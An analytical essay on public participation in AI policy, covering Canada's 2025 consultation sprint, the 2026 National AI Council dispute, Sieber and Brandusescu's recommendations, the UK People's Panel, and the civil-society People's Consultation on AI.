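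The other term is participation. The strategy says Canadians should "actively shape" how AI is used and have a meaningful voice in public debates about it. The actions under that heading fund AI courses, tools for students, job placements and support for artists and Indigenous-led projects. Unions get a place in new alliances on workforce training, but no action gives the public a lasting role in AI policy. This strongly supports Sieber's complaint that governments offer education where people want influence. The strategy also says that Canadians must trust AI to use it, and must use it to benefit from it. In 2023 Brandusescu and Sieber had already objected to that kind of reasoning because it treats distrust as an obstacle, when some people have good reason to distrust AI.

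### The sprint on Arnstein's ladder

The public part of the sprint belongs on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation, because people could speak but the government kept all the decision-making power. The task force was one rung higher, at placation, because its members had an official advisory role. The invitation-only meetings on AIDA gave some companies a similar position, while most citizens had no role. Canada therefore moved up the ladder between 2022 and 2025 but stayed within what Arnstein called tokenism.

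The ladder ranks participation by how much authority the public has, so the sprint would stay on the same rung even if evidence showed that the answers changed the strategy. To reach partnership, the sixth rung, the sprint would have had to include negotiation between the government and representatives of the public over the strategy. Evidence that the answers changed the strategy would still count against the claim that citizens had no influence. ISED could supply this evidence by publishing a draft from before October 2025, or by explaining why it accepted or rejected the main proposals. Researchers could also match the published answers to the strategy's text, as Spangher and colleagues did for American regulations.

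The government defends its short consultation mainly by citing the need for speed. The Prime Minister's Office has said that government action "must match the speed of AI", and a strategy may be useless if the technology has changed by the time it is published. Solomon originally promised the strategy by the end of 2025, which left little time for a longer consultation.

The strategy came out seven months after the consultation closed. ISED published its summary on February 2, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the day the open letter had proposed as the deadline for comments. The government could not have known in October that the strategy would be so late, but once the timetable slipped, it could have reopened the survey for a few weeks. The software that made the analysis so fast would have made that easier.

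### The dispute over the national AI council

On October 2, 2026, Carney created a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy should develop. The council has 13 members, and policy decisions remain with ministers and their departments, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Carney would help set the agenda. The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that the council is at least the fourth AI advisory council under the Liberal government.

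The members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, a venture capitalist, a McKinsey adviser, a former banker and Carney's former principal secretary. Two members, the economist Ajay Agrawal and the investor Patrick Pichette, had served on the 2025 task force. The task force's union researcher and the head of the First Nations Technology Council are not on the new body.

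That month, the civil society campaign AI by All published an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The signatories acknowledge the council members' experience but object that the council has no designated representatives of civil society, labour, disabled people or young people. They want permanent places for these groups and a separate process for Indigenous participation, designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments.

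The government has other councils for particular concerns. One deals with labour, and in November the government named 14 people to another on culture (Nichols, 2026, *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*). But a culture council is unlikely to have much say over police software or hospital data, whereas the national council advises across the whole government. Its members can raise a problem before a department has settled on a policy, which is an advantage even without a vote.

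More seats on the council would leave the decision with ministers. A union representative could argue against a system that monitors workers, and the minister could still approve it.

### Whether the pattern is only Canadian

Aaronson and Moreno found that Australia, the United States and Colombia did no better than Canada at showing people what became of their comments. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States received 326 on AI models whose weights anyone can download, and Colombia received 73 on a plan for adopting AI ethically. None of the three advertised its consultation widely.

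Canada had 11,300 participants, about 22 times Australia's total, from a population roughly one and a half times as large. Aaronson and Moreno chose countries that had published the comments they received, and mentioned that Canada had withheld its comments for privacy reasons. So ISED improved on Canada's earlier practice when it released the sprint data with names removed.

Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the three governments for hearing from less than 1% of their populations. Canada's consultations, like almost any others, would also fall below 1%, but a small group can be informative if it resembles the public. Colombia's respondents did not resemble the public, as academics sent 42 of the 73 responses and civil society organisations sent three.

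## What real civic involvement would require

Sieber has written much more about what is wrong with public involvement in AI than about what should replace it. Her most detailed proposals are in the 2023 brief to Parliament on AIDA, which she wrote with Brandusescu. The joint literature review describes many other ideas, but most come from the work it reviews, and Sieber and her colleagues do not endorse them all.

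### The recommendations to Parliament

Brandusescu and Sieber wanted the government to redraft AIDA outside ISED, with help from departments that had already studied the effects of AI. An independent body would supervise the law, and no agency would both promote AI and regulate it. Outside auditors would get access to the inner workings of AI systems and test them with other data. AI companies would pay into a trust to fund these audits. They would also finance bonds to cover any harm they cause, much as mining companies do for cleaning up their waste.

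For workers, Brandusescu and Sieber recommended whistleblower protection, stronger rights to bring class actions, and councils that give employees some control over how AI is used at work. They also took up Johnson and Acemoglu's idea of a data union, whose members would bargain together over their data so that a platform could not use data from one group to extract better terms from another.

Most of these measures would make AI companies more accountable without giving the public a say. An independent regulator staffed by lawyers and engineers could ignore residents as easily as ISED did. But an audit could give people the facts they need to challenge a system.

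One recommendation in Brandusescu and Sieber's brief is that an AI act should include a right to take part in "the choices to develop and use AI systems". They attach several conditions. The government should even out differences in resources, for instance by paying members of citizens' assemblies. People should be able to take part without technical training and without having to accept that AI is beneficial. They must be free to disagree and must have "significant influence", including over whether to ban or retire a system.

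The brief contains no procedure for most of these principles. It does not specify who could enforce the right or how much influence is significant. Brandusescu and Sieber want to include both the people a system directly affects and the wider public, but they do not explain what should happen when the two groups disagree. A short brief can reasonably leave drafting to legislators, but Sieber and the government disagree most about the amount of influence, so a law that promised only "significant influence" would move the dispute to the courts or back to the department.

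### Four meanings of "meaningful"

Sieber and colleagues found few explicit definitions of meaningful participation in the literature, and writers who used the phrase meant different things by it. Suppose a department uses software to score welfare claims for signs of fraud, and suspends payment on any claim that scores above a cutoff until an official has checked it.

- *Having a voice* means that claimants can tell the department what a suspended payment does to them. The department listens and then decides.
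- *Building capacity* means that claimants gain the knowledge, money or confidence to take part. The department might pay for an adviser who can explain how often the software flags honest people.
- *Sharing the decision* means that the department cannot act alone. A board of officials and claimants has to agree on the cutoff before any payments stop.
- *Contesting or dismantling the system* means that claimants can challenge the software and get it shut down. An individual appeal is a weaker form of this, because it restores one person's payment while the software goes on flagging others.

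People can have one of these without the others. Claimants might understand the software thoroughly but have no power over it, or be able to shut it down without having helped design it.

Some authors discussed in the joint review think participation should amount to lasting justice, which requires ways to investigate, contest and even dismantle a system. Sieber and her colleagues report this view but don't adopt it as their own definition. In the brief, Brandusescu and Sieber come close to it when they call for public influence over shutting systems down. But they leave the power to order a shutdown with the government, which could refuse claimants who press for one.

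### Who sets the question and who decides

The most common method in the articles that Sieber and colleagues reviewed was participatory design, which involves the people affected by a system in designing it. The agency or developer normally sets the task and keeps the final decision. In one of the most ambitious projects, community members helped define what an algorithm should optimise and built models of how it should decide. Claimants given that role might want the welfare software to minimise wrongful suspensions, whereas the department had wanted it to recover as much money as possible.

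Participatory design would give citizens real influence, but it usually begins after someone has decided to build the software. Critics cited in the review say that it often becomes a form of labour or consultation for show. Even expert designers may fail to foresee what an AI system will do in use.

Whoever writes an algorithmic impact assessment sets the questions, and the agency usually decides what to do about the answers. Sieber and colleagues warn that these tools favour whatever is easy to count. An assessment of the welfare software might record that 200 claimants sent comments, but not that all 200 opposed it. Auditors may also narrow their work when the organisation they audit pays them, a problem that Brandusescu and Sieber's trust could reduce. Sieber does not reject such tools altogether. By 2023 she had advised on the design of two AI risk assessments and led the public participation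 subgroup of an IEEE working group on AI procurement.

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit lets communities, instead of developers, define what counts as a technical or social failure. A developer might count only the honest claimants whom the software flags by mistake. Claimants might add cases where the software flags a claim correctly but the family has no money for food during the check. The toolkit gives the community more control over what gets evaluated, but the department can still ignore the findings. The community also needs time to do the work, and probably information from the vendor.

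A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, usually chosen by lottery, to hear evidence and make recommendations. The organisers normally set the question and choose the experts, and the government decides which recommendations to adopt. Brandusescu and Sieber list assemblies, citizens' juries and permanent citizens' panels among several "field-tested" methods, but do not say which method suits which decision.

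A lottery partly answers the objection that volunteers are unrepresentative, since it does not rely on whoever has the time and interest to come forward. But it can miss the people most affected. If 5% of the population receives the benefit, a randomly chosen group of 11 has a 57% chance of including no recipients, while a group of 100 has a less than 1% chance. Organisers can reserve seats for recipients, but they then have to decide how many, and that choice could affect the group's conclusions because taxpayers may tolerate more wrongful suspensions than claimants would.

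Volunteers can still be the right people to ask about harm. A department that wants to know how its software goes wrong should look for people whose payments it has stopped, even if they don't represent the wider population. It has more reason to seek a representative group when it is deciding how much fraud to tolerate in exchange for fewer mistakes.

### When to ask

Sieber and colleagues call the timing of participation a "Goldilocks issue" because it should come neither too early nor too late. If the welfare department asks the public before it has chosen any software, nobody knows which data the software will use or how many honest people it will flag, so people can say little more than that the system should be fair. If the department waits until the software is ready, people can respond to actual error rates, but by then the department has signed the contract and may be willing to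 change only the wording of its letters. The vendor may also update the software after launch, replacing the version people approved.

Sieber and colleagues do not claim to know the right moment to consult citizens. Brandusescu and Sieber recommend starting as early as possible, which avoids asking too late but risks asking too early. The department could instead ask several times, before it buys the software, before it launches it, and after every major update. It would also help if the department could shut a system down, because then a late objection could still matter. AI by All wants permanent places for civil society on the national AI council, which would also avoid relying on a single moment.

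Participation takes time, and critics object that it is too slow for AI. Brandusescu and Sieber accept the delay and argue for "slow regulation". They say AI models will change society so much that the broadest possible discussion is needed, and they expect it to reveal harms that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Companies keep selling AI while the public deliberates, which weakens this reply. More than a year after AIDA died, Canada still had no enforceable AI law, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Slow regulation works best where the government can also delay the use of AI, as the welfare department can by waiting to buy the software.

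Davies and Tennison (2025) argue in *The Participatory Turn* that participation doesn't have to be slow, and that even a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for public input "at speed and at scale". Both work at Connected by Data, a British campaign for communities to have a say over data and AI, and one of their examples is a panel they organised.

### The UK People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI met alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Sortition Foundation randomly selected 11 people to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions, levels of deprivation and familiarity with AI. Over four days they tried AI tools, spoke with experts and attended sessions of the AI Fringe, a separate event. They watched the Summit on a livestream.

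Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, report that members mainly felt fear at the start and became more hopeful as they learned the limits of tools such as ChatGPT. This seems to support the experts who think education will calm the public, but the members also made seven recommendations, including a British system of AI governance with citizens "at the heart of decision-making", a global AI body that includes citizens, and training for workers. They also wanted something like a flight recorder for AI models, whose records companies would share when things went wrong.

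The panel's demand for a role in decisions is weaker evidence of public opinion than it may seem, because the organisers campaign for participation and had asked the panel to imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI.

The panel had no power over any decision. It presented its recommendations to people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Connected by Data (2024) reports that two members later spoke at the TechUK Digital Ethics Summit. In March 2024, the organisation described a continuing "ripple effect" on discussions about policymaking, which is a much weaker claim than saying that policy changed. A year later, Davies and Tennison wrote that public participation efforts "remained firmly on the margin".

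The panel is better evidence on speed, since it reached a collective position in four days, not counting recruitment and preparation. Its recommendations were very general, perhaps because it had to consider the whole field of AI. The same 11 people might have been more specific about a single welfare system.

Tennison and Davies use a similar point to answer the objection that local groups cannot govern global companies. They argue that many important decisions are about how a particular workplace, school or hospital uses AI. For example, people may accept software that sends patrols to streets with many burglaries but reject it when it increases police stops in neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents. Unions, patient associations and school boards already have ways to discuss such questions.

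This works for decisions about how AI is used. A patient association could persuade a hospital not to replace mental health support with a chatbot, but it has no control over how the developer trains the chatbot. National governments have more leverage. Brandusescu and Sieber want Canada to bar AI companies that take part in human rights abuses anywhere in the world, and suggest turning the developers of the most widely used models into public utilities. A single country would struggle to impose either measure on a foreign company it depends on.

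### Canada's People's Consultation on AI

The groups that boycotted Canada's national sprint launched their own People's Consultation on AI on January 21, 2026. According to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), the organisers asked "whether–and how–AI should be adopted and governed in Canada". In its survey, the government had mostly asked how to proceed. Some academics who supported the launch wanted a right to refuse AI.

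People could take part in the People's Consultation on AI by sending a basic submission or an advanced one that drew on expertise, or by holding a small gathering in their community (Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026)). The organisers provided guides for each. Telecommunities Canada, a non-profit that promotes local community networks, based its *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026) on its members' online answers and a Zoom discussion.

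The consultation stayed open for two months, twice as long as the sprint, and drew 65 submissions. Twelve came from group discussions, so more than 65 people took part, but almost certainly far fewer than the sprint's 11,300. Future of Good reports that several submissions mentioned job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public sector AI, and another group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI.

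Anyone could take part in the consultation, but before it closed, Carson (2026) noted in *People's Consultation on AI* that open consultations like it may struggle to be representative and to influence policy. Carson was about to run a workshop for the consultation, so the assessment was not hostile. Advocacy groups were the most likely to hear about the consultation, and the sprint's critics had the most reason to respond.

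The organisers sent the submissions to Carney and two of his ministers on March 30. Their covering email, which Marita (2026) forwarded to fellow participants, asked the government to consider the submissions in future AI policy and to acknowledge receiving them. No public reply has turned up. The national strategy came out about two months later. Much of it had probably been written by the time the organisers sent the submissions, so they may have arrived too late to affect it.

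The People's Consultation therefore had no power over a decision either. Its organisers could ask a more open question than ISED had, but they could not make ISED respond. In July the Government of Canada (2026) opened another consultation, on AI transparency, which supporters of the People's Consultation had also called for. As with the national strategy, this match is weak evidence that the People's Consultation influenced the government.

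### When companies run the exercise

AI companies can also ask the public for advice. That advice could affect how a company trains its models, which a hospital or town council cannot control. But the company sets the question, interprets the answers and makes the decision. It could ask thousands of people how its chatbot should discuss welfare and never ask whether it should sell fraud detection software to welfare departments. Advertising such an exercise as democratic approval of the company's products would be participation washing.

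Davies and Tennison report that participants at the unofficial symposium Sieber helped organise in Paris in 2025 questioned whether Meta's governance team could turn its experiments with large-scale engagement into meaningful change. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, described how hard it is to find people inside firms to champion participation.

Despite these doubts, companies may act on what they hear. To find out whether they do, outsiders would need the same before-and-after evidence as for the national sprint. Brandusescu and Sieber recommend audits of AI systems, but these would provide that evidence only if auditors could also see companies' internal decisions.
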